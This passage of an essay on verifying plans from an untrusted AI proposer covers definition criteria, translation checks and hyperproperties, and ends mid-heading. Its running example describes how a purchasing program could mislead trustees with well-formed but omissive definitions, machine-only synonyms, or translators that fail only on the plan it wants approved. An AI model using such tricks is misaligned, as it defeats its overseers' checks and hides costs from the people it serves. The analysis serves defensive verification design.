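Henrik Böving and Mirek Olšák (2026) discussed on Lean's forum a proposal to let whoever sets a challenge attach a test, for example that the answer must be an actual numeral such as 38. Böving, who develops Comparator, refused to add the feature because someone could attach a worthless test and then claim that Lean's checker was easy to fool. Olšák replied that setting a challenge and solving one should be kept apart. He seems to be right about safety, since a test written by the challenger is part of the trusted claim, just like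 the theorem. But such a test is easy to write for numerals because everyone knows beforehand what a numeral looks like, and it is harder to write for a concept that the prover has yet to invent.

Most of the evidence for the remedy comes from problems that avoid this difficulty. Lean's public benchmark for AI systems, for instance, accepts problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of preparation. Its organisers keep the statement in a trusted file and let the solver write only the proof. Success on the benchmark shows that this arrangement works when the vocabulary is already good enough.

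The charity would run into a definition hole if its trustees asked the program to devise a fair measure of a standby's cost and prove that the contract stays below £10,000 on that measure. The program could choose "money paid on signing" and give a valid proof. The trustees already know that tests on ordinary purchases would not rule this measure out, but they could require the program to define its measure using only payments and days. They could then at least replace the new term with its definition wherever it appears and read what the program had actually proved.

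## Requiring a definition that can replace each new term

When the claim itself must use a new term, as with the program's measure of a standby's cost, the checker depends on the term's definition. Logicians have worked out what such a definition must do, and software can check most of these requirements without understanding the concept.

### Eliminability and non-creativity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out two criteria. Let L be the old language, and let L⁺ be L with a new term and its definition added.

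- Eliminability: for every sentence A of L⁺, there is a sentence B of L that L⁺ proves to be equivalent to A.
- Non-creativity: any sentence of L that L⁺ proves, L can already prove.

Eliminability means that a reader can always replace the new term with its definition. If a "light" contract is one whose payments total less than £1,000, then "every contract with the printer is light" becomes "every contract with the printer has payments that total less than £1,000".

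Non-creativity, which the encyclopedia calls conservativeness, means that the definition adds no information about anything the old language could already describe. In the encyclopedia's example, deciding how to use a word should not teach anyone something new about the moon. A definition therefore cannot introduce new factual claims, even true ones. If the proposer has learned something new about how banks process payments, it can report that as a separate factual claim with its own evidence.

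### How a definition can prove that 3 = 4

The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave a well-known example of a definition that looks harmless and fails the second criterion. It introduces an operation * on whole numbers:

x * y = z if and only if x < z and y < z.

The numbers 1 and 2 are both less than 3, so 1 * 2 = 3. They are also both less than 4, so 1 * 2 = 4. So 3 = 4, a sentence that doesn't contain the new symbol. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a proposer that got this definition accepted could "prove" that any contract costs at most £10,000.

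The mistake is writing "x * y = z", which presupposes that x and y determine exactly one z, when here every number above both of them qualifies. For new operations and new names, the encyclopedia therefore also requires a proof in the old language that exactly one thing fits the definition. If x * y were instead the smallest number greater than both x and y, then 1 * 2 would be 3, and the definition would be legitimate.

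The same error is easy to make in ordinary words. Suppose the program defines "the charge" of a contract as c if the contract leads to a payment of c. If a contract leads to payments of £100 and £200, its charge equals both, so 100 = 200. The notation also assumes that every contract has a charge, so the definition wrongly implies that every contract leads to a payment.

### Two harmless statements that are harmful together

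A proposer could also skip the definition and simply offer axioms about its new term. Let k be the standby under which the supplier will certainly claim £50,000 on day 20, and suppose the program asks the checker to accept these statements:

1. k is a standby.
2. A standby never leads to a payment.

Together they imply that k never leads to a payment. This claim is false, and it uses only the checker's old vocabulary, but the checker could not have proved it without them. The two statements therefore fail non-creativity, because they appear to explain a word but assert something new about payments.

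If the checker accepts only the first axiom, "standby" might apply to every contract, and nothing follows about payments. If it accepts only the second, "standby" might apply to no contract. Each axiom therefore passes when tested alone, so the checker has to test everything the proposer has added so far together.

Requiring a real definition removes the problem. As with "exposure" earlier, no definition of "standby" makes both statements true, so the program cannot prove both.

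### Conservative extensions and the cost of checking them

When a whole theory is non-creative, logicians call it a conservative extension of the old one. It can prove new statements that use the new terms, but any statement it proves in the old vocabulary was already provable in the old theory. Amin's requirement on changes to an interpreter was a version of this for programs.

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to check whether an addition to an ontology changes what the old terms imply. In computing, an ontology is often a file of terms with axioms that relate them, and people in fields such as medical informatics regularly extend or merge these files. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, wanted a program to warn developers of such changes. They worked in description logics, which are restricted languages for stating things like "every web service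 has at least one input".

One of their examples starts with that axiom and adds a particular service, "mywebservice", which takes an integer and an array as inputs, where no integer is an array. Nothing new about web services in general follows from this addition, so the developer can safely use the larger file wherever the smaller one worked. The developer then adds that mywebservice also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. This second addition is not conservative, because it rules out a mywebservice whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which was possible before. Ghilardi and colleagues call a description that a change makes impossible in this way a witness. The developer can look at the witness and decide whether they intended the change.

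In ALC, the basic description logic they studied, a program can always settle the question, but the problem is complete for a class called 2ExpTime. In the worst case, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size n, which is already about 4 billion at n = 5. Ordinary questions in ALC, such as whether every C is a D, take time that grows like 2ⁿ. Witnesses can also be enormous. Ghilardi and colleagues construct a series of ontologies whose size grows at most in proportion to n², and by n = 3 the length of the shortest witness is a number with more than 600 digits.

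They also found that the running time is only singly exponential in the size of the old ontology and doubly exponential in the size of the addition, so checking one small definition against a large vocabulary takes not much longer than ordinary reasoning. But an untrusted proposer decides how large the addition is, so a verifier that runs this test needs a time limit and should refuse any addition that exceeds it.

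Later work found that the difficulty depends heavily on the language:

- Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, showed that in a richer language, ALCQIO, the problem is undecidable, so no program can always answer it correctly.
- They also considered a stricter version of the demand, under which every situation that the old theory allows must remain possible after the new terms arrive. That version is undecidable even in ALC.
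- In EL, a lightweight language designed to make ordinary questions fast, checking is still exponential in the worst case, as Lutz and Wolter found in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*.
- For a restricted kind of EL file, in which no definition is circular, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter, in *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, describe a working tool that lists the differences between two versions. They tried it on versions of the NCI ontology.

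Whether an addition has new consequences in the checker's old terms can also depend on what the checker's language can express. Suppose a checker has a rule that every contract has a payment, and can state what kinds of payment a contract has but cannot count them. The proposer adds that every contract has a "fixed" payment and a "variable" payment, and that no payment is both. The checker can derive nothing new in its old terms, but if it could count, it could derive that every contract has at least two payments. So if the trustees later add counting to the checker's language, they must test every earlier addition again.

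### Accepting only explicit definitions

A designer can avoid the general problem by refusing arbitrary axioms and accepting only definitions in a standard form. The left side contains the new term, and the right side is an expression that doesn't contain that term and has no variables beyond those on the left. Without the condition on variables, a "cheap" contract could be defined as one costing less than y, and the same contract could be cheap when y is £5,000 but not when y is £3,000. For a new property, such as "light", this form alone guarantees both criteria. For a new name or operation, the proposer must also prove that exactly one thing fits the definition, and the verifier checks the proof.

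This restriction excludes less than it might seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any definition in classical first-order logic that meets both criteria is equivalent to one in the standard form. This includes some definitions that look circular. For example, people usually define powers by the rules m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. The second rule uses the operation it is defining, but a theorem of arithmetic supplies an equivalent definition that does not. The proposer has to find such an equivalent, which may be difficult, but the checker's work stays simple.

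A proposer will usually want to build one definition on another, which is safe as long as each uses only old terms and terms already defined. The expansions can still become very long. Suppose the first definition uses the word "payment" twice, the second uses the first new term twice, and so on for 30 definitions, which fit on a single page. Replacing every new term with its definition expands the thirtieth to 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, occurrences of "payment", which would take about 34 years to read at one per second without a break.

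A computer can store the short version and work with it, so the verifier can still check a proof that uses such a chain, but the trustees can't read what the program has proved. They could read the 30 definitions one at a time, as mathematicians do, but this works only if the intermediate terms mean something to a person, and the proposer chooses those terms. Limiting the expanded length seems a sensible additional rule, although it will exclude some useful concepts.

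### Terms that make new distinctions

Eliminability also means that a new term cannot help the checker distinguish two acts with the same full description in the old vocabulary. Any old sentence is true of both acts or of neither. Every sentence with the new term is equivalent to an old sentence, so it too is true of both or of neither. For example, no measure that the program defines from payments on days 1 to 30 can distinguish a claim on day 31 from doing nothing.

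A term that did distinguish those acts would fail eliminability. Such terms are common in ordinary life. Someone can point at a branch and say "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie", even though, according to the encyclopedia, the language may have had no way to single out that insect before. People can use the name "Charlie" without being able to replace it with a description in the old words.

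A capable proposer may have many concepts of this kind. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. They propose coining new words for the machine's concepts and argue that an unfamiliar word discourages people from assuming they already understand it. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a neural network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. The charity could do the same, because trustees would have to look up the definition of a measure called "M7" but might rely on the ordinary meaning of one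 called "exposure".

They also answer the objection that existing words are enough because people can always give a longer description. They concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason for people to want new words, but it matters less to a verifier, which can easily replace a word with a long expression. If their concession is right, requiring every new term to be replaceable only makes descriptions longer. However, the concession is about descriptions that can use a whole natural language, and most fixed vocabularies are much smaller. A concept that takes a paragraph to describe in English may be impossible to express in a language that covers only payments and days.

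### The plug-in test

When no exact definition is available, a designer can ask for an approximate one and test whether it behaves like the term. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained only its numbers.

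They taught each word by example. To each of 700 training questions, they added an instruction such as "Give me an X answer", and they paired the result with three sampled answers that all had the same trait, such as flattery or brevity. They then tested the word on 100 other questions. Adding it closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, on average over seven traits.

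Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked the model what the word meant. It had never seen a description of the trait, but its replies were often informative. To check them, the researchers replaced the new word in the original instruction with its stated meaning and measured whether the answers changed as they had with the new word. They call this plug-in evaluation. They tried single-word synonyms that the model suggested and longer descriptions that another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The table gives the share of the gap that each synonym or description closed.

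| Trait | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions scored well on most traits, but a high score doesn't show that a description means the same as the word. The description for wrong answers scored 127%. Its instructions included replying with a random word or string of characters and making spelling mistakes. Such answers are certainly wrong, but the description requires much more than wrongness, and a score for wrongness alone doesn't measure the rest. Eliminability means the description must be equivalent to the word in every sentence, while the plug-in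 test compares only one trait, averaged over 100 questions.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because the words reliably change a model's behaviour in a way that a human reader would not expect. For instance, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

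A machine-only synonym can pass the plug-in test even when a person would learn almost nothing from it. If the charity's program defined its measure with such a word, the definition might predict the program's behaviour fairly well and still mislead every trustee who read it. Using a second AI system as the reader might not help, since Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did. Both models come from Google, so it is unclear how far these synonyms carry over to other developers' models.

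Language models can also fail in the opposite way, by misinterpreting a word that people understand. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym cut the quality of machine translation almost in half on average. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as the verifier, because a rewording that people would consider trivial could change its judgement.

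The Gemma experiments had no adversarial proposer. The researchers chose the traits and the training examples, and nothing rewarded Gemma for describing a word misleadingly. An adversarial proposer could use a word that means "short, except when the question concerns a certain supplier" and describe it as meaning "short". If none of the 100 test questions mentioned that supplier, the description would pass.

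### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A trusted person might instead learn a concept from examples, without a definition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human.

They represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal numbers. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had also considered. If z⁺ stands for AlphaZero's internal numbers at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a worse one, they looked for the simplest v such that

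v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step they compared. A vector of this kind picks out something that the better plan has more of. They also allowed for the reverse case, in which the better plan avoids something.

Most of these vectors were useless for teaching. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system find similar moves, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not new enough compared with games between people. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

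Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each, in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on the same concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. The share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's moves rose from 0% to 42% for one player, from 33% to 58% for another, and from 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% for the other two. If each phase contained a third of the puzzles, the rise from 38% to 44% was a single puzzle. The study includes a concept that a player did not learn. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that the results "suggest an improvement", which seems suitably cautious for four people and so few puzzles.

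The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without a shared vocabulary. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this move as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. As a definition, this label would badly fail eliminability, because it also fits many moves that AlphaZero would never play.

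The result gives some hope that people can extend a verifier's vocabulary with concepts that nobody can define. But the grandmasters were scored on whether they agreed with AlphaZero, so if the teacher were an untrusted proposer, a perfect pupil would learn to approve whatever it recommends. AlphaZero's training didn't reward it for misleading the grandmasters, because their approval played no part in it. Chess also has an independent check, since anyone can play the moves and see who wins. The charity, however, can find out whether the program's idea of a cheap contract is a good one only by signing the contract and waiting.

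### Well-formed definitions that leave out the harm

Requiring exact definitions is therefore still safer when the proposer is untrusted, even though it excludes concepts that might be useful. But the proposer still decides what to define, and the two criteria do not limit what a definition may leave out.

This can happen by accident, as it does with division by zero. Mathematicians don't normally divide by zero, but formal systems often need every expression to have a value, so people stipulate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of setting x/0 to 0 for every x. This definition meets both criteria, but it makes some odd sentences true. Dividing two different numbers by the same number can now give the same result, since 5/0 = 3/0.

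The purchasing program could define the "daily rate" of a contract as its total payments divided by the number of days between the first payment and the last, or as £0 if that number is zero. This definition gives every contract exactly one rate and uses only payments and days. A contract with a single payment of £50,000 on day 20 has a daily rate of £0, because its first payment is also its last. The program can then validly prove that the daily rate is below £1,000.

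Replacing "daily rate" with its definition changes the claim to "Either all the payments under this contract fall on one day, or they total less than £1,000 for each day between the first and the last." A trustee who reads this should notice that the first alternative allows a payment of any size, which the phrase "daily rate" would have hidden.

Omissions are harder to notice. The measure "money paid on signing", which leaves out the £50,000 on day 20, meets both criteria, and the claim that uses it is true and contains only familiar words once expanded. The program may even call this measure "total cost", because a definition that only stipulates a meaning doesn't have to match earlier usage.

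The trustees can object only if they know that something happens on day 20, and the definition gives them no reason to check. They would need to compare the definition with the plan's effects (*Requiring the translation to match what the plan does*). If several measures fit all the contracts they already understand, they would also need a rule for choosing between them (*Deciding between translations that all fit the known cases*).

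## Requiring the translation to match what the plan does

A definition such as "money paid on signing" can meet every logical requirement and still omit the £50,000 that the charity pays on day 20. A designer can catch this by having someone work through both the plan and its translation, and reject the translation if the results differ.

### The commuting square

Working through a contract here means following its clauses day by day on paper, before anyone signs it. For the standby with a certain claim on day 20, the test has four steps:

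1. Follow the contract in its own terms and record the agreed observables, which here are the amounts the charity pays each day. The record shows £50,000 on day 20 and £0 on every other day.
2. Translate the contract with the proposer's bridge, which gives an empty list of payments.
3. Follow the translation and convert the result back into amounts per day. This gives £0 on all 30 days.
4. Compare the two records. They differ on day 20, so the bridge fails.

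Mathematicians draw this as a square, with the plan and its translation at the top and their behaviours below. The square "commutes" if both paths from the plan to its observables give the same answer. Let run_new follow a plan in the proposer's terms, run_old follow a description in the fixed vocabulary, "back" convert the result, and π discard everything except the agreed observables. For a plan p and a bridge B, the test is

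π(run_new(p)) = π(back(run_old(B(p)))).

*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a real error that this test exposed. A two-instruction program for a RISC-V processor began by jumping to address 8, where there was no instruction. When an interpreter ran it directly, the program halted there. The translated program never halted, because the translator had modelled only the instructions. The two versions matched on every observable after the first step but differed on "halted" after the second. The test reported the second step and the "halted" observable, so the developer knew where to look.

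The proposer must not supply run_new, because it could then specify that suppliers never claim. For the same reason, it must not write the verifier's model of the world. The verifier needs a trusted way to follow plans written in terms that its own rules lack. This is demanding, but a clerk can follow a contract's clauses without having a view on how to measure its cost.

A translation can still be useful to a verifier that can follow the plan directly, because following the plan once covers only one course of events. If the supplier's claims depend on whether the price of paper rises or falls on each of 30 days, there are more than a billion courses to check. Translating the plan into a simpler language may let a program check them all at once, which is why Kirsch translates programs.

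### Simulation and refinement mappings

To cover every course of events, engineers compare single steps instead of whole runs. A model simulates a plan if someone can pair the plan's states with the model's states under these conditions:

- The plan's starting state has a partner among the model's starting states.
- Partners have the same observables.
- If the plan can move from s to s′, and t is a partner of s, then the model can move from t to some partner of s′.

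Applying the last condition repeatedly shows that every run of the plan has a run of the model with the same observables.

A refinement mapping does the pairing with a function from the states of a detailed specification to those of a more abstract one (Abadi and Lamport, 1988, *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*). Under this function, each detailed step becomes either an abstract step or no change, and each behaviour the detailed specification permits becomes one the abstract specification permits.

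*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives two specifications of a system that receives whole numbers and outputs the average so far. Given 3 and then −2, it outputs 3 and then ½. The first specification stores every number received, while the second stores only their count and sum. After each output, a mapping from the first to the second converts the stored list to its count and sum, so (3, −2) becomes a count of 2 and a sum of 1. A checker then has to confirm only that the mapping takes every starting state of the first specification to a starting state of the second, and every step of the first to a step the second permits.

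An untrusted proposer can safely supply a mapping of this kind for a plan's internal workings, because the verifier can check those conditions itself. It can't safely supply the mapping for observables because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, nobody can say whether one specification implements another without first agreeing how their visible states correspond. In their example, one specification sets a register to −3 and the other sets it to the seven bits 1111100, which represent −3 under one common convention for negative numbers, −4 under another, and 124 as an ordinary binary number. A proposer that chose the convention could choose whether the two specifications match (*Deciding between translations that all fit the known cases*).

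A correct translation may also have no refinement mapping. Suppose one specification chooses ten numbers in advance and then displays them, while another chooses each number as it displays it. They look the same from outside, but no function can map the states of the second to states of the first, because the later numbers haven't been chosen yet. Abadi and Lamport add variables that record the past or predict the future, and prove that a mapping then always exists if the specifications meet three conditions. Lamport and Merz say they never managed to use the original prediction variables on a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind. Manolios proved that a mapping always exists in a different framework, which represents the possible futures at each point as branches. A verifier that requires a refinement mapping will reject some good plans, but this requirement won't cause it to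 accept bad ones.

### Why a safety proof needs a model that omits nothing

An over-approximation is a model that simulates the plan and may also do things the plan cannot. Suppose a contract has three states, "signed", "delivered" and "overspent". It starts at "signed" and must never reach "overspent". The table shows what can happen when the model's steps differ from the contract's.

| Contract's real steps | Model's steps | Verdict on the model | Result |
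|---|---|---|---|
| Signed → delivered | Signed → delivered, delivered → signed | Safe | Correct approval |
| Signed → delivered | Signed → delivered, delivered → overspent | Unsafe | False alarm |
| Signed → delivered, delivered → overspent | Signed → delivered | Safe | Missed harm |

The first two models are over-approximations, meaning that every run of the contract is also a run of the model. If no run of such a model reaches "overspent", then no run of the contract does either. This argument fails for the third model, which omits a step and so does not include the harmful run.

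Over-approximations can also make checking take much less computation. If the supplier may claim only when paper prices rise, a model can ignore prices and let the supplier claim on any day. If payments in this model never exceed £10,000, the contract is safe at every price. If a run of the model exceeds that limit, the checker tests whether the contract itself allows that run. If it doesn't, the checker restores some of the detail and tries again. Kirsch tried this method on six problems from hardware verification competitions. Three could be settled with some of the detail still missing, and the other three needed all of it.

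Matching run by run also changes the verdict on the standby with a 10% chance of a claim. The contract has two runs, one with a payment of £50,000 and one with no payment. A description that gives the payment as £0 omits the first run, and one that gives the expected £5,000 matches neither. A description that includes both runs passes the test, and the checker then refuses the contract because one run breaks the limit. A designer who imposes this requirement has in effect chosen to apply the limit to the maximum payment rather than the expected payment.

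### Translators written by untrusted language models

Kirsch built a system called Hurdy-Gurdy to test whether checks like these can compensate for untrusted translators. It has 13 languages, including processor instruction sets, Python and a notation for chemical reactions, and 15 registered translations between them. The July 2026 evaluation covers 13 of those translations. Separate language-model agents wrote the translators, each from a one-page brief, and only automated checks tested whether the translations kept the programs' meaning.

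The paper needs similar caution because Kirsch discloses that language models generated all the code and most of the text, and that no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. He designed the architecture and decided what to build and claim. A script regenerates most of the measurements, and the Lean proof assistant has checked the core theorems, but untrusted language models still wrote the software that produces the measurements.

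Each translation declares which observables it preserves and whether it is exact or an over-approximation. It also declares how strong its guarantee is, on a scale with four levels:

1. No guarantee.
2. The translator always gives the same output for the same input, which may still be wrong.
3. The translation is faithful on the runs that the square test has checked.
4. The translation is faithful on every program it covers.

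A chain of translations has only the guarantee of its weakest step. One chain translates a C program into RISC-V instructions, then into BTOR2 (a language for hardware checkers), and finally into SMT-LIB (a standard input language for logic solvers). The first step uses an ordinary compiler, which has only the second level of guarantee because Hurdy-Gurdy has no C interpreter to compare it with. The square tests therefore start from the compiled program, and if the compiler made a mistake, every later translation can be faithful to the wrong program.

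Two translations can each pass their own test and still fail when combined. Suppose the first turns a contract into a schedule of amounts and currencies, and the conversion back uses both to work out the cost in pounds. The second simplifies the schedule and is guaranteed to preserve only the amounts. The conversion back could then report a payment of 10,000 in another currency as £10,000. Kirsch's rule is that a chain of translations preserves an observable, such as the cost in pounds, only if every later translation keeps the information needed to recover it.

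### Replaying a counterexample

A solver at the end of such a chain can give two kinds of answer, which need very different amounts of trust. If it reports that a program can reach a bad state, it also supplies inputs that lead there. The system converts those inputs back into the original language, runs the program on them and checks whether it reaches the bad state. In one of Kirsch's cases, a solver reported that the input x = 4 would break an assertion in a Python function, and running the function with x = 4 did break it. After a successful replay, nobody has to trust the translators or the solver. Errors in them can still hide a real counterexample, but a false one would fail the replay. The interpreter and the small replay program still have to be correct.

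If the solver reports that no input leads to a bad state, there is nothing to replay. The answer is then reliable only if every translation in the chain is faithful for every input and the solver made no mistake. A checked certificate can rule out a solver mistake. Kirsch asked whether any number x, squared in 64-bit arithmetic, gives 3. None does, because a square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. He also asked a harder question, whether 2³¹ − 1, which is prime, is the product of two numbers between 2 and 65,537. The solver produced an 11.8-megabyte proof that it is not, and a formally verified checker confirmed the proof. The whole process took about five seconds. Such a certificate covers only the translated question, so it cannot reveal whether the translation changed the original one.

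For that, Kirsch relies partly on two independent translation routes from RISC-V to BTOR2, one based on the written processor manual and the other on a formal model of the processor. On 78 questions about ten test programs, both routes gave the same answers as the interpreter. But two routes can also agree because both are wrong in the same way, so if the proposer wrote both translators, their agreement would be very weak evidence that they are correct.

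Most of the system's "no" answers also cover only a fixed number of steps. One recorded defect turned "no violation within k steps" into "no violation", even though there was a violation at step 93. The charity's checker could likewise miss a violation on day 31.

This asymmetry favours an objector over a proposer. The proposer claims that no run of the plan does harm, which is the harder claim to check. An objector claims that a particular run does harm, and the verifier can check that by replaying the run, even if the objector is as untrustworthy as the proposer. A designer might therefore invite rival AI systems to submit counterexamples, although their failure to find one would not prove the plan harmless.

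### What the checks caught and missed

Kirsch lists 24 defects from the project's history. The cross-checks on the translations caught 15, and audits and controls on the checking tools caught another seven. One of the seven was in the code that read the output of a proof checker. The code looked for the word "VERIFIED", which also appears in "NOT VERIFIED", so it accepted every proof. The developers found this only when they submitted a proof that should have failed.

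A serious weakness of the square is that it misses errors shared by both sides. In another defect, the RISC-V interpreter and one of the translators both treated a multiplication instruction as addition, so both sides gave the same wrong answer and the test passed. A manual audit found the error. Kirsch's method assumes that the interpreter is correct, and tests this assumption by comparing the interpreter with outside references.

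The list cannot show how many defects went undetected. To estimate that, Kirsch planted errors in one translator and ran three sets of checks on each altered version: the square tests, questions answered by both routes, and the 78 questions with known answers. In the final round, the square tests caught 51 of the 55 altered versions, and the known-answer questions caught the other four.

In earlier rounds, two errors that confused two kinds of right shift escaped all three sets of checks because the test programs shifted zeros, for which both kinds give zero. After the developers improved those tests, an error that replaced "less than" with "less than or equal to" escaped because no test compared two equal numbers. The developers fixed that too. The final score of zero comes from tests that they had improved against the same families of error, and Kirsch warns against treating it as an escape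 rate of zero. Even if the 55 errors had been a random sample of all possible errors, the true rate could have been about 5%.

He also planted six errors in both the interpreter and the translator to imitate the multiplication defect. The square tests caught none. Checking against the second route caught four, and checking against an outside simulator of the processor caught all six. In the first attempt, the simulator check had missed one error, which confused signed with unsigned comparison, because the tests never compared a negative number with a positive one.

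None of the planted errors came from an opponent. An opponent could write a translator that fails only on the plan it wants approved, so new tests on that plan would matter more than the translator's past record, though they would cover only the inputs that someone tried.

The method also covers only behaviours that end after finitely many steps and that the program and its inputs fully determine, so it excludes systems that keep interacting with their surroundings. Most contracts, and most things an AI agent does, would have to be simplified considerably before the test could apply. Any interpreter also differs from the physical machine (*Checking the act itself and treating descriptions as hints*).

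### Translations that are faithful and nearly empty

A translator can avoid all mistakes by handling one instruction correctly and refusing everything else, so Kirsch also scores each translator against a list of constructs from the language's specification, which the translator's author cannot shorten. Both routes from RISC-V handle all 96 constructs on the RISC-V list, while the Python translator handles only 11 of 27.

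A translation can also accept everything while conveying almost nothing. In *A Logical Framework to Model Software Development by Multiple Agents*, Pitsiladis and Stefaneas (2022) consider two programmers who work in different languages from the same specification. They require a translation between the programmers' work to preserve entailment and simulation. If one statement follows from another, or one program can do everything another can, the same must hold for their translations. They prove that if both programmers have valid programs with correct and complete descriptions, such a translation exists in at least one direction.

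The proof constructs this translation:

- Every true statement becomes one fixed true statement.
- Every false statement becomes one fixed false statement.
- Every program that can do at least as much as some valid program becomes the second programmer's current program.
- Every other program becomes the empty program.

This translation never changes whether a statement is true, so every valid inference stays valid. But it has only four possible outputs, and Pitsiladis and Stefaneas call it trivial. If the charity's program used such a translation, "the supplier will claim £50,000 on day 20" might become "2 + 2 = 4", which is true but gives the checker no reason to refuse the contract.

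The square test rejects this bridge if the agreed observables include daily payments, because "2 + 2 = 4" cannot reproduce the payment on day 20. A proposer that chose the observables could leave payments out. With no observables, Kirsch's version of the test would compare only the number of steps. The verifier's designers therefore have to choose the observables, and they can include only things their vocabulary can express (*Handling harms that the vocabulary cannot express*).

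### Secrecy and the refinement paradox

Even with well-chosen observables, an over-approximation can make a leak of private information look harmless. Suppose a program that knows a customer's four-digit PIN has the specification "prints some digit". A program that prints the first digit of the PIN meets this specification, but anyone who knows how the program works learns that digit of the PIN from the output.

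Each run can be written as a pair (s, d), where s is the first digit of the PIN and d is the digit printed. The specification "prints some digit" allows all 100 pairs, so the output rules out no PIN. The leaking program has only ten runs, (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (9, 9). All ten are among the 100, so the specification over-approximates the program and passes the square test for over-approximations. The verifier can then correctly prove that the specification keeps the PIN secret, and approve a program that reveals the PIN's first digit.

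The argument from the three-state example fails here because secrecy isn't a property of single runs. No single pair is a leak, since a program that printed random digits would sometimes produce (4, 4) too. The leaking program differs because it never produces pairs such as (4, 7).

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this distinction precise. A trace property P is a set of permitted runs, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. If T satisfies P, so does every subset of T. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. A subset of T might not belong to H, so removing runs from a secure system can make it insecure. This problem is known as the refinement paradox, because removing runs makes a system more specific, which computer scientists call refining it.

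Over-approximations are safe for one kind of rule, but their extra behaviour can also let a plan pass a limit on an average that it should fail. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. The charity might likewise limit the average cost over a contract's possible outcomes to £10,000. If a contract always costs £15,000, an over-approximation that also allows a cost of £0 has an average of £7,500 and passes.

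For any rule about secrecy or averages, a designer can avoid this by requiring an exact translation, meaning one with the same set of runs as the plan. The observables must then include both the secret and the output. But many plans are practical to check only when the translation is inexact.

Another option is a stricter rule that still holds when runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider show that this works for "safety hyperproperties", which a system can break only through a finite set of finite observations. An example is "no two runs print different digits". If two of the plan's runs broke this rule, the over-approximation would contain matching runs that also broke it, so a proof about the model transfers to the plan. The verifier would refuse the model "prints some digit" because it breaks the rule. A program that always prints 7 could pass if its model were accurate enough. The rule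 also excludes a harmless program that prints random digits.

A verifier can check a rule about pairs of runs by running two copies of the program side by side and treating them as one larger system, a method called self-composition. The rule then becomes an ordinary rule about that system, which is that the two outputs never differ. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) developed HyperLTL, a logic for stating rules about several runs at once, and a prototype program that checks some of these rules.

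Some leaks involve how often something happens. A program might print the first digit of the PIN nine times out of ten and a random digit otherwise. All 100 pairs are then possible, as they are for a program that prints only random digits, so comparing the two sets of pairs shows no difference. Clarkson and Schneider's framework can represent probabilities as part of a system's states, but the test can detect this leak only if the designers include those probabilities among the observables.

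## Deciding between translations that all fit the known cases

Comparing a translation with a plan's effects works only if people have agreed on how to express those effects in the old terms. They haven't agreed for the standby with a 10% chance of a claim, because the money already paid, the expected amount and the maximum all fit every past purchase. The verifier's designers therefore need a way to choose among the three without leaving the choice to the proposer.

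### Green and grue

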